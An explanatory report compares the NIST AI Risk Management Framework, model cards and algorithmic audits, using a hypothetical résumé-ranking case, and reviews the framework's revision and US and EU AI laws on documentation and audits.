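# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, Model Cards and Algorithmic Audits in an Organisation's AI Risk Assessment

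## The three tools and the work each does

In an AI risk assessment, an organisation works out what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is, and whether to use the system anyway. Three tools can help. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and lists outcomes for an organisation to reach. A model card is the developer's record of what a model is for and how it performed in tests. In an algorithmic audit, an auditor examines whether a system, or a claim about it, meets stated criteria and reports the result.

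Managers may use one of the three tools in place of the others because all three tend to reach them as documents about the same piece of software. A hiring example shows why this causes problems.

A hypothetical company has bought a résumé-ranking model from a vendor and must decide whether to use it. The vendor has supplied a model card. The company screens 10,000 job applicants a year, 6,000 in group A and 4,000 in group B. (The groups could be men and women, or people under and over forty.) NIST (2025) gives hiring as an example of a use for which an organisation might write a profile, which is a version of the framework adapted to one setting.

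### Risk

NIST's *Framing Risk*, an excerpt from the framework, defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. Consequences can be good as well as bad, but most of the work concerns harm.

The hiring company is hypothetical, and so are the error rates in this example. Suppose its software misreads the layout of one résumé in 500 and drops that applicant to the bottom of the list. With 10,000 applicants a year, this fault affects 20 people a year. Suppose also that once in ten years a faulty update scrambles the whole ranking for a month before anybody notices. About 830 people apply in a month, so this fault denies a fair chance to an average of about 83 applicants a year. The rare fault is the larger risk, by roughly four to one, although a recruiter could work at the company for years and see only the common one.

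But a single total can hide differences between groups. If the 20 misread résumés are spread evenly across all applicants, everyone has the same 1-in-500 chance of being misread. If all 20 come from group B, the chance is 1 in 200 for that group and zero for group A. The total is the same in both cases, but an employment lawyer would treat them differently. NIST warns that harms may fall differently on different groups, and that the people harmed are not always users of the system. Job applicants, for example, never use the software that reads their résumés.

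The figure also needs to be compared with a human baseline. Recruiters misread résumés too, and if they lose 60 good applicants a year through tiredness, a machine that loses 20 may be an improvement. NIST asks for such a baseline where a system replaces or assists human work, but admits that the comparison is hard because machines do the tasks differently. When nobody can produce a credible number, the risk is unknown rather than low or high.

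*Risk tolerance* is the level of risk an organisation has decided in advance to accept. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after it applies its safeguards. If the company has recruiters recheck résumés with unusual layouts, and they rescue 15 of the 20 applicants, the residual risk from that fault is the five applicants they miss.

### Models and systems, developers and deployers

People, including regulators, use "model" and "system" loosely. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent definition of either term. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers set by training) and their architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers). A system consists of one or more models, an interface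 that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. They had neural networks such as large language models in mind, and a résumé ranker may be something simpler, but the distinction still applies well enough. Similarly, according to a recital of the EU's AI Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

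A risk assessment is more useful if it defines the system more broadly still, to include the people and procedures around the software. NIST takes this view because some risks arise from who operates a system and the social setting in which they operate it. In the hiring case, the model turns a résumé into a position on a list. The system also includes the program that extracts text from the applicant's file, the cut-off below which no recruiter looks, the recruiters, and any process for rejected applicants to complain. If the company moves the cut-off from the top half of the list to the top tenth, the number of people it rejects unread rises from 5,000 to 9,000, even though the model has not changed.

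Where the boundary lies can also determine who is to blame. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the application AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because components they had added at the system level had elicited the material.

The *developer* builds the model or system and the *deployer* puts it to use. One organisation can be both. Here the vendor is the developer and the hiring company is the deployer. They will not see the same risks, because the vendor often does not know how a customer will use its product, and the customer may not realise that its use carries dangers the vendor never considered. NIST also points out that the two may measure risk by different methods, and that the developer may not disclose its own. NIST says everyone involved shares responsibility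 for making the system fit for its purpose. That seems right, but it leaves open how large each share is, which the parties will argue about if something goes wrong.

### NIST and its framework

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. According to NIST (2009), Congress founded the agency in 1901 because American measurement lagged behind that of Britain, Germany and other economic rivals, which held back industry. Its work now ranges from atomic clocks to computer chips. *NIST*, by the engineers' association IEEE, says the agency does not regulate industries or enforce mandatory standards.

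Congress asked for a voluntary framework, and NIST released version 1.0 of the AI RMF in January 2023. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the current US administration's name for all AI.

The framework groups its outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. An outcome is a state of affairs, such as the organisation having set and documented its risk tolerance. The organisation largely decides how to achieve each outcome. NIST also publishes a companion Playbook of suggested actions and says users may adopt as many or as few as suit them.

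A law differs from the NIST framework because a regulator or court can penalise an organisation that breaks it, although a legislature or customer can give the framework legal force by writing it into a statute or contract. With a certifiable standard, an outside body can check an organisation against the standard's requirements and issue a certificate. The best-known such standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. According to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), it specifies requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes by which an organisation runs its AI work. Ireland's national standards body, NSAI, offers certification to the standard and says applicants usually begin by studying it, comparing their own practice with it, and closing the gaps.

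NIST issues no such certificate for the AI RMF. A customer learns little from a vendor's claim that it "follows the NIST framework" unless the vendor also shows which outcomes it has reached and how. An ISO certificate is firmer evidence, but only of how the vendor manages its AI work in general. The hiring company would still not know whether this model ranks résumés well.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance. NIST also acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself create accountability or the right incentives. Those depend on commitment from senior management.

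### Model cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card, a record of one to two pages to accompany a trained model. They had noticed that people who wanted to use a model in a particular setting could not learn about its systematic errors beforehand, and that these errors tended to surface only after the model was in use and had harmed someone. The developer uses the card to state the model's intended uses and its test results, broken down by group and by other conditions that matter. When they release a model, developers of the most advanced AI now also publish a longer system card covering its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards.

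A buyer should keep in mind that the developer normally writes the card and, in the hiring case, also wants to make a sale. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a card's accuracy depends on its author's integrity, and doubted that anybody could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent deliberately or accidentally misleading ones. They recommended using other checks alongside cards, including third-party audits.

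"Model Cards for Model Reporting" assumes that a card accompanies a model after a careful review has concluded that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks. The card does not prove that such a review took place. Even if the vendor did hold one, it could hardly have weighed the benefits and risks of a use it did not know about.

### Algorithmic audits

A commonly referenced definition comes from *AI auditing* (2024), which describes an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with the aim of accountability. This excludes an assessment of "our AI" in general, which has no identified target, and an expert's good impression after looking over a system, which isn't based on articulated expectations. The definition allows any target and any criteria. According to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), the criteria often come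 from company policy, industry standards or regulations, which can vary widely in strictness.

Sources disagree on what "independent" means. *AI auditing* uses it to mean that the assessors are operationally separate from the engineers who built the system, though both groups may work for the same company. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter about what it calls a criterion audit. The auditor must be external, stand apart from the relationship between customer and supplier, have no conflict of interest, and use criteria that the public can read. A separate team at the vendor could audit the résumé ranker under the looser definition, but under the stricter one even the hiring company could not, because it is the customer. A buyer who hears that a product "has passed an audit" should therefore ask who did the audit and what they checked.

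### Why one tool cannot replace another

Suppose the vendor's card is complete and accurate. It describes the test data and reports results for each group with margins of error. One of those results is that the model places qualified applicants from group B well below equally qualified applicants from group A. The system would still be unsafe to use on the 4,000 people in group B, and a manager who only checked that the vendor had supplied a card would not find this out.

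Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample model card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card shows that when the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups. A reader can therefore avoid using the model where this fault would matter. The fault may be tolerable in an application that picks out fun moments from a photo album, but it is less tolerable in hiring.

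Suppose instead that the company hires an auditor and asks only whether the system shortlists people from both groups at the same rate. The auditor finds that it does, and the system passes. Picking one applicant in ten at random would also pass, because it would shortlist about 600 people from group A and 400 from group B, or 10% of each, regardless of whether any of them can do the job. The auditor answered the question correctly, but the company also needed to ask whether the ranking picks out good candidates.

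New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) studies audits of a different technology, the software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence, but it cites research on the New York audits which suggests that an audit can comply with the law and still assess bias incompletely. The paper uses the term "audit washing" for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system. On this view, a poor audit can be worse than none, because people relax once they hear that a system has passed.

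The framework would help the hiring company up to a point. If its managers had worked through the outcomes on context and purpose before they hired anybody, they would probably have noticed that they did not want to buy a fair lottery. But they cannot honestly mark an outcome about testing as reached without test results, which have to come from the vendor's card, an auditor or their own tests. Even if they reached every outcome, they would still have to decide how much risk to tolerate, because NIST leaves that to the organisation. If the evidence showed that, even after rechecks, five applicants a year would lose their chance because of their résumé's layout, somebody at the company would have to decide whether five was few enough.

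## How the NIST framework is organised and how it is being revised

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST then issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework* dates the first draft to 17 March 2022 and the second to 18 August. Dhiman's *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) gives 26 January 2023 as the release date of the finished version.

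The document is a little over 40 pages and has two parts. In Part 1, NIST explains what it means by AI risk and trustworthy AI. Part 2 contains the Core, which is the list of outcomes, and a short chapter on profiles. People who use the framework tend to go straight to the Core, but many of its outcomes make little sense without Part 1.

### Harms, and why they are hard to measure

NIST sorts harms by who or what suffers them: people, organisations, or wider systems, including the natural environment. In the hiring case, an applicant whose résumé the software misreads loses a chance at a job. The company misses out on a good employee and may face a lawsuit. If 300 employers buy the same ranker, all 300 may reject the same applicant. This wider harm is easier to miss because each employer's records will show only one unremarkable rejection.

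Much of Part 1 is about why these harms are hard to measure. Some of the reasons apply to any bought-in product, such as a vendor and a customer using different methods. Others have more to do with AI. NIST says that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk, and that people can oversimplify or game existing measures. For example, if the vendor scores its ranker by how often it agrees with human recruiters' past decisions, a model that copied every decision, including the prejudiced ones, would score 100%.

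Results also depend on when and where someone tests the system. A vendor may test its product on tidy files in a laboratory, while real applicants upload photographs of paper résumés. Some risks stay hidden at first and grow as the system or its surroundings change. It's also hard to know what to test for if nobody can see how a model reaches its outputs, or if the developer has kept poor records.

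In an appendix, NIST lists ways in which AI differs from ordinary software. One that matters a great deal in hiring is that the "ground truth", the correct answer against which a tester would check the system, may not exist or may be unavailable. The hiring company will eventually see how well the people it hired do their jobs, so it can find out that the ranker recommended a bad candidate. But it has no direct way to find out that the ranker placed a good candidate too low, because it never sees how the people it rejected would have done. NIST also warns in the appendix that training data can go stale, and that AI systems may therefore need more frequent maintenance than other software.

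NIST does not expect organisations to eliminate risk, and thinks that trying to do so can waste resources they need for the worst problems. It suggests giving higher initial priority to systems trained on personal data and systems whose outputs affect people, and a résumé ranker fits both descriptions.

NIST also says that if a system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage that risk. Its examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already happening, and catastrophic risk. This only slightly qualifies NIST's refusal to prescribe a risk tolerance, since the organisation still judges for itself whether a harm is severe.

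### The seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the last chapter on risk, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The questions in the right-hand column below apply them to the hiring case.

| Characteristic | Meaning | A question for the hiring company |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does the job it is for, and goes on doing it under the expected conditions | Do the people it ranks highly turn out to be good at the work? |
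| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Could a bad hire in this post injure somebody? |
| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected events, or fails gracefully | Can applicants raise their rank by hiding text in the file? |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results | Do applicants know that software ranked them, and whom to ask about it? |
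| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means | Can a recruiter find out why an applicant came 900th? |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over information about them | What does the vendor do with the résumés afterwards? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation deals with discrimination and other harmful bias | Do equally qualified people from groups A and B get similar ranks? |

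NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics. The earlier example of shortlisting applicants by lottery shows why. A lottery is easy to understand, needs almost no personal data, and gives both groups the same chance. It would do well on most of the characteristics in the table, but it would be useless for choosing staff.

Accountability and transparency also have a special place because they relate to all the rest. A transparent system can still be inaccurate or unfair, but if a system is opaque, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it has any of the other characteristics.

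NIST distinguishes between telling people how a system reached a decision (explainability) and helping them understand why it did so and what the decision means for them (interpretability). A recruiter might learn that the ranker gives weight to years of continuous employment, but still not know whether a low rank means "unsuited to this job" or only "unlike the people we hired before".

NIST distinguishes three sources of bias in its discussion of fairness, all of which can occur without anyone being prejudiced. Systemic bias comes from the practices of organisations and society. Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples. Human-cognitive bias comes from how people think, including how they interpret the system's output. NIST adds that removing harmful bias from predictions does not guarantee a fair system, since people with disabilities may still be unable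 to use it. If a blind applicant's screen reader cannot operate the upload form, that applicant never appears in the data, so comparing selection rates will not reveal the problem.

The characteristics can conflict. For example, NIST notes that techniques for protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which in turn affects judgements about fairness. The vendor might protect applicants by adding a random whole number between −2 and +2 to each published count of shortlisted people. If 400 of the 4,000 applicants in group B reach the shortlist, the published rate will lie between 9.95% and 10.05%, so the change hardly matters. But if 4 people in a subgroup of 40 reach the shortlist, the published rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The company could not tell whether that subgroup is shortlisted at half the rate of everybody else or at one and a half times that rate. The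 privacy measure therefore obscures results most for small groups, which often have the most to fear from a biased system.

NIST says that analysis can show how large such a trade-off is but not how to resolve it. That depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should be open about its choice and able to justify it. NIST also says that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. This is more sensibly read as allowing an organisation to give up a little privacy for a little accuracy, but not to make up for unfairness with excellent security, because a literal reading would make most trade-offs pointless.

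### The Core

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the outcomes into the four functions, then 19 categories, then 72 subcategories. A label such as "Map 2.2" means the second subcategory in the second category of Map.

| Function | Subject of its categories | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies; who is accountable; workforce diversity and human oversight; a culture of discussing risk; listening to outsiders; suppliers | 6 | 19 |
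| Map | The context of use; what kind of system it is; its benefits and costs; risks in its components; its effects on people | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Choosing methods; evaluating the system; tracking risks over time; checking that the measurements work | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Ranking and answering risks; increasing benefits and reducing harm; suppliers; monitoring, recovery and communication | 4 | 13 |

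Govern concerns the whole organisation, while the other three functions can apply to a single system. NIST therefore describes Govern as cutting across the other three. A company with five AI systems might write one policy on who may approve them, but it would need to map each system separately.

The subcategories are short, and their requirements are easy to miss. Under Govern 2.3, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. Executives need not make every decision themselves. The head of recruitment at the hiring company could choose the ranker if a named executive accepts responsibility for the choice. If the executives learn about the ranker only when a rejected applicant sues, the company has not achieved this outcome, regardless of its written policy.

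Under Map 2.2, the organisation records the system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output. NIST adds that the record should contain enough information to help the relevant people make decisions and act on them, which is harder. Suppose the ranker was trained on few résumés with foreign qualifications. Recording this on page 140 of a technical manual would not help a recruiter who has never opened the manual, but a note beside the affected applicant's rank would.

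Under Measure 1.1, the organisation chooses ways to measure the risks it found under Map, starting with the most significant, and records the risks and characteristics that it will not or cannot measure. That record may be the most useful part of the function, because without it, good results on the things that were easy to test can pass for a complete assessment. The hiring company would have to write down that it cannot measure how many good applicants the ranker rejects, and whoever approves the purchase would have to read that.

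Under Manage 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should go ahead, and it may decide against proceeding. NIST's accompanying guidance, *Manage*, notes that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem and recommends formally weighing the system's risks against its benefits. The organisation should already have had one chance to stop, because NIST expects the work under Map to inform an initial decision on whether to proceed. Stopping at that stage costs less. The hiring company might realise from its mapping alone that it has only 30 vacancies a year in a specialised trade, and that two experienced recruiters could read the résumés.

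About half of the 72 subcategories, including 15 of the 18 under Map, call for some kind of written record. Far fewer set a standard that the system itself has to meet. One exception is Measure 2.6, under which the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe and that its residual risk does not exceed the risk tolerance. Under Measure 2.11, which is more typical, the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. It could therefore find that the ranker treats group B very badly, document this, and truthfully report that it had met Measure 2.11. The result should then stop the purchase under Manage 1.1, but only if the person making that decision reads it and acts on it.

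### Why NIST does not call it a checklist

NIST states that the actions in the Core are neither a checklist nor necessarily a sequence of steps. Some organisations may apply only some of the categories and subcategories, while others have the means to apply them all. Once an organisation has some governance in place, it may carry out the functions in any order, although NIST expects most to start with Map and then move on to Measure or Manage.

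One reason is that organisations differ in size and in what their systems do. A firm of 20 people that uses AI to sort its photographs does not need the same paperwork as a hospital. Another is that later findings can send a team back to earlier work. Suppose the hiring company tests the ranker and finds that it misreads résumés in two columns. It has to go back to Map and ask who sends such résumés. If the answer is mostly people who use a free template from the public job centre, the fault harms unemployed applicants, and the company needs a new measurement. A team that had already marked Map as complete might not go back.

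Some subcategories still logically come before others, as NIST accepts. An organisation cannot show that residual risk is within its tolerance until it has set that tolerance.

Because the framework is flexible, a vendor that says it follows it may have picked only 10 subcategories, perhaps the 10 it had already achieved. A checklist would be cruder, but an outsider could see which items the vendor had not completed.

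### The Playbook and profiles

NIST's Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory and explains the thinking behind it. When NIST released version 1.0, it planned to update the Playbook often and review comments on it twice a year. According to a notice on *Measure*, one of the Playbook's chapters, the next update will follow the revision of the framework.

NIST describes several kinds of profile:

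- A *use-case profile* applies the outcomes to one setting, such as hiring or fair housing, in light of the user's own requirements, risk tolerance and resources.
- A *current profile* records which outcomes an organisation reaches now, and a *target profile* records which ones it needs to reach.
- A *cross-sectoral profile* covers a technology or activity that many industries share, such as large language models or buying software.

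Comparing current and target profiles is probably the most practical of these for a company new to the framework. Suppose the hiring company decides that 40 subcategories matter for its use of the ranker, and finds that it has achieved 25. The other 15 are its gap, which it can plan and budget to close. It should weigh them by importance, because one missing outcome on telling applicants how to appeal may matter more than ten on internal procedure. NIST prescribes no template for a profile, so two companies' profiles may be hard to compare.

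NIST published its own cross-sectoral profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, on 26 July 2024. Dhiman reports that this Generative AI Profile identifies twelve areas of risk that generative AI creates or makes worse, and proposes more than 200 actions, each tied to one of the four functions. An unsigned online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists the twelve:

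- information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- confabulation, where a model presents something false as fact
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias
- human-AI configuration, or how people and the system work together
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene or degrading content
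- the value chain, meaning the suppliers and components behind a system

Most of these have little to do with recruitment. But if the vendor built its ranker on a large language model that summarises each applicant, confabulation becomes a serious risk, because the summary might list a degree the applicant doesn't have or leave out one they do. Twelve risk areas and 200 actions are a lot for a small company to read, so it would do well to discard the irrelevant areas first and note why.

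More profiles may follow. In April 2026 NIST issued a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's main page on AI, lists it under the AI RMF. A concept note comes before a draft, so a power grid operator cannot yet apply it as it could the Generative AI Profile. Dhiman also mentions proposals from outside NIST for a profile on AI agents, which use other software and act with some independence.

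*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is a profile of the Cybersecurity Framework, a separate piece of NIST guidance, although its name may suggest another addition to the series. A vendor that follows it may have protected its ranker well against intruders without having checked whether the ranker is fair.

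### The order to revise the framework

When NIST published version 1.0, it expected to hold a formal review no later than 2028. The White House intervened before then with its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025. According to a notice that now heads NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the plan tasked the agency with revising the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

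The order most affects the framework's text on diversity. The category Govern 3 opens, "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes are prioritized". Under Govern 3.1, a diverse team informs decisions about risk, and NIST's examples of diversity include demographics, disciplines and experience. Under Map 1.2, the people who establish the context of use reflect demographic diversity and broad expertise. Outside the Core, NIST recommends demographically diverse teams in the chapter on audience, and an appendix lists experts in diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility among the people who may help design a system.

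Govern 3 also includes an outcome that has little to do with the order. Govern 3.2 concerns policies that define who does what when people and AI systems work together, and who oversees the systems. Deleting the whole category to comply with the order would unintentionally remove this outcome on human oversight.

Neither of the other two terms, "misinformation" and "climate change", appears in the Core or in the chapter on the seven characteristics. The closest text to climate change is Measure 2.12, under which an organisation assesses the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing its models. Measure 2.12 could stay as it is if the order is read narrowly, but a broad reading would require removing it, perhaps along with the references to harm to the planet. The natural place to look for misinformation is the information-integrity section of the Generative AI Profile,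 but NIST describes its task as revising the AI RMF 1.0, which is a separate document.

NIST's notice does not include the administration's reasons for the deletions, but a reasonable case can be made for them. The framework is voluntary, so it works only if people choose to use it, and many Americans see diversity programmes as a political cause rather than a way to find faults in software. A company that dislikes Govern 3 may ignore the whole document, including the parts on testing. If a government agency tells companies to treat misinformation as a risk, they may suppress lawful speech that officials dislike. And a company assessing one résumé ranker can say little of use about its effect on the climate.

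However, NIST gave a practical argument for diverse teams, saying that they share ideas and assumptions about a technology more openly, which helps them notice problems. In hiring, for example, a recruiter who once took five years off to care for a parent might think to test résumés with gaps in them, and a colleague who uses a screen reader might try the upload form. NIST cites no study for the claim in that passage, though, and a team could also find these faults by following a good list of test cases. The argument supports diversity of experience and expertise, which the order need not affect, more strongly than demographic diversity, but in practice the two overlap.

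A second objection is that deleting a word does not remove a harm. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for an election, voters who rely on that date will miss the vote whether or not a federal document uses the word "misinformation". NIST could still cover this harm by writing about false or inaccurate output instead, so the effect of the order depends largely on how literally NIST carries it out.

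Companies build policies, training and contracts around the framework's wording and numbering, and they will be slower to do so if they expect another rewrite after the next election. This seems a stronger objection to letting each administration edit a technical reference than any complaint about particular words, since few words are in dispute. In the short run, the hiring company would lose little, because it could still choose a mixed team and the laws against discrimination in hiring do not depend on what NIST writes.

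### The draft of version 2.0

NIST announced the draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 on 9 December 2026 and asked for public comment. The new name follows the executive order on "super intelligence" that the White House unveiled on 29 September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). At the same event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. NIST's main AI page, last edited the day after the event, is now also titled "Super intelligence".

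The illustration for the announcement shows the same four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. An organisation that has arranged its work under these headings can probably keep them, but the categories and subcategories underneath may change, as may the seven characteristics. Under the numbering rule in version 1.0, the first number changes only with a major revision, and a minor one would be 1.1. If NIST still follows that rule, "2.0" suggests that the changes go beyond deleting some words.

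The draft may also change after the comment period, so from here on "AI RMF" and labels such as Measure 2.11 refer to version 1.0, which is still the finished text. A company that starts an assessment now should record the version number in it. Otherwise, someone who reads the assessment in two years may look up Govern 3 and find a different outcome, or none.

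## When a law, regulator or customer requires one of the tools

Some laws give companies a reason to follow the NIST framework, and others require documents or audits. A company should find out which laws apply to it before deciding how much more to do. Several of the best-known ones affect only developers of the most advanced AI models. For an ordinary employer, the laws that apply depend largely on where it does business and where its applicants live.

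### Legal protection for following a framework

Texas gives some protection to companies that follow a framework, but does not require them to follow one. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, including intentional unlawful discrimination. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the governor signed the Act on 22 June 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

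The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes the protection as a safe harbour that shields a company from liability if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The act's wording is narrower. It protects a defendant that *discovers* a violation in one of several ways, including through an internal review process if the defendant also substantially complies with the profile or another recognised framework. On this reading, a company that first learned of its violation from the attorney general would probably have no defence, even if it had carefully followed NIST's guidance. The provision is badly worded and a court might prefer DLA Piper's reading, but a company would be unwise to count on that. It should follow a framework and also run reviews that can find problems before the state does.

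The act names the Generative AI Profile, not the AI RMF itself. A company whose ranker does not generate text would presumably rely on the AI RMF, or on ISO/IEC 42001, as "another" recognised framework. The act also refers to the most recent version of the profile, so a company that adopted the 2024 text will have to follow any revision.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. After that, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it does not. The penalty for a continuing violation can reach $40,000 a day. If a consumer complains, the attorney general may demand a description of the system's purpose, training data, performance metrics, known limitations and monitoring. A good model card would contain most of this information, which is a reason to keep one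 in Texas even though the act does not require it.

In the hiring case, this protection may be worth less than it seems. The act prohibits only intentional discrimination, and a disparate impact (a practice that harms one group more than another) is not enough by itself to prove intent. If the ranker places qualified applicants from group B too low because of an unintended flaw, the company has not broken this act, but it may well have broken federal discrimination law, where the Texas defence does not help.

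Colorado's 2024 act went further and imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers. As Dhiman notes, it also recognised both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as the basis for an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove. But the act never took effect. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The law firm Davis Polk lists mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of care among the provisions the legislature left out of the new version.

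Colorado has also removed the legal defence for following the NIST framework. The signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* contains no such provision, although Mills (2026) writes in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that following the framework can still serve as a defence there. A company that adopted the framework mainly for legal protection in Colorado should therefore not expect to get it.

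### Laws that require documentation

The new Colorado act mainly requires documentation. From 1 January 2027, a developer must give each deployer a statement of the system's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of data used in training, its known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. This statement is close to a model card, but the developer need not publish it, and the act does not expressly require test results for each group, which the hiring company needs most.

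The deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the tool materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the tool's part in it. That person can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human review the decision. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, and must not simply defer to the software. The developer and deployer must each keep records for at least three years.

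The act covers job applicants who live in Colorado, and it lists ranking as one way a tool can influence a decision. Suppose the hiring company does business in Colorado and 200 of its 10,000 applicants live there. If recruiters read only the top tenth of the list, and Colorado applicants rank about as well as everyone else, the company will reject about 180 of them unread and owe each one an explanation.

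The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. If each missing explanation counted as a violation, 180 of them could cost $3.6 million. The real figure would probably be far lower, because the attorney general must normally allow 60 days to fix a violation, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly or no fix is possible. The attorney general's department has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement does not bind the department later. The objection is reasonable, since companies can't plan on the department remaining lenient.

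NIST leaves open how developers and deployers should divide responsibility, but the Colorado act partly settles the question for discrimination cases. Each party bears fault in proportion to its part in the violation, and the act voids most contract terms that would make one party cover the other's liability for discrimination. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to, so the "intended use" line in the vendor's documentation is legally important. If the line says "for ranking applicants to office jobs" and the company uses the tool to rank applicants for lorry-driving jobs, the company may have to bear the whole loss.

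The start date is not quite certain. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 1 January 2027 as both the effective date and the deadline for detailed rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the start. Colorado also faces federal pressure. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal singled out Colorado's earlier act even though the state had already repealed it.

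California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and only where software substantially replaces human judgement. A cut-off below which no recruiter looks at applicants would seem to qualify. The business must give people notice beforehand and normally offer them a way to opt out or appeal to a human. It need not offer either if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A company probably could not rely on this exception safely without having tested the tool.

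The European Union's AI Act requires much more documentation for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring. Before selling such a system, the developer must prepare technical documentation of how the system was built, trained and tested, and how people can oversee it. Regulators can demand this documentation, but it is not public. The deployer gets separate instructions for use, which must cover the system's accuracy and known risks. Breaches of these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

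These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that legislators moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the unexpectedly heavy burden on companies partly to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. It also simplifies documentation for small and mid-sized companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

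Separate duties already apply to developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives their start date as 2 August 2025 and the start of enforcement as 2 August 2026. *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, by the law firm Kennedys, adds that models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's code of practice for these models includes a model documentation form, with fields for details such as the model's size, training data and energy use. The developer gives some of this information to companies that build on the model, and the rest to regulators on request. The code is voluntary, so a developer may document its model in another way, but documentation is still required unless an exemption applies, such as the one for some open-source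 models.

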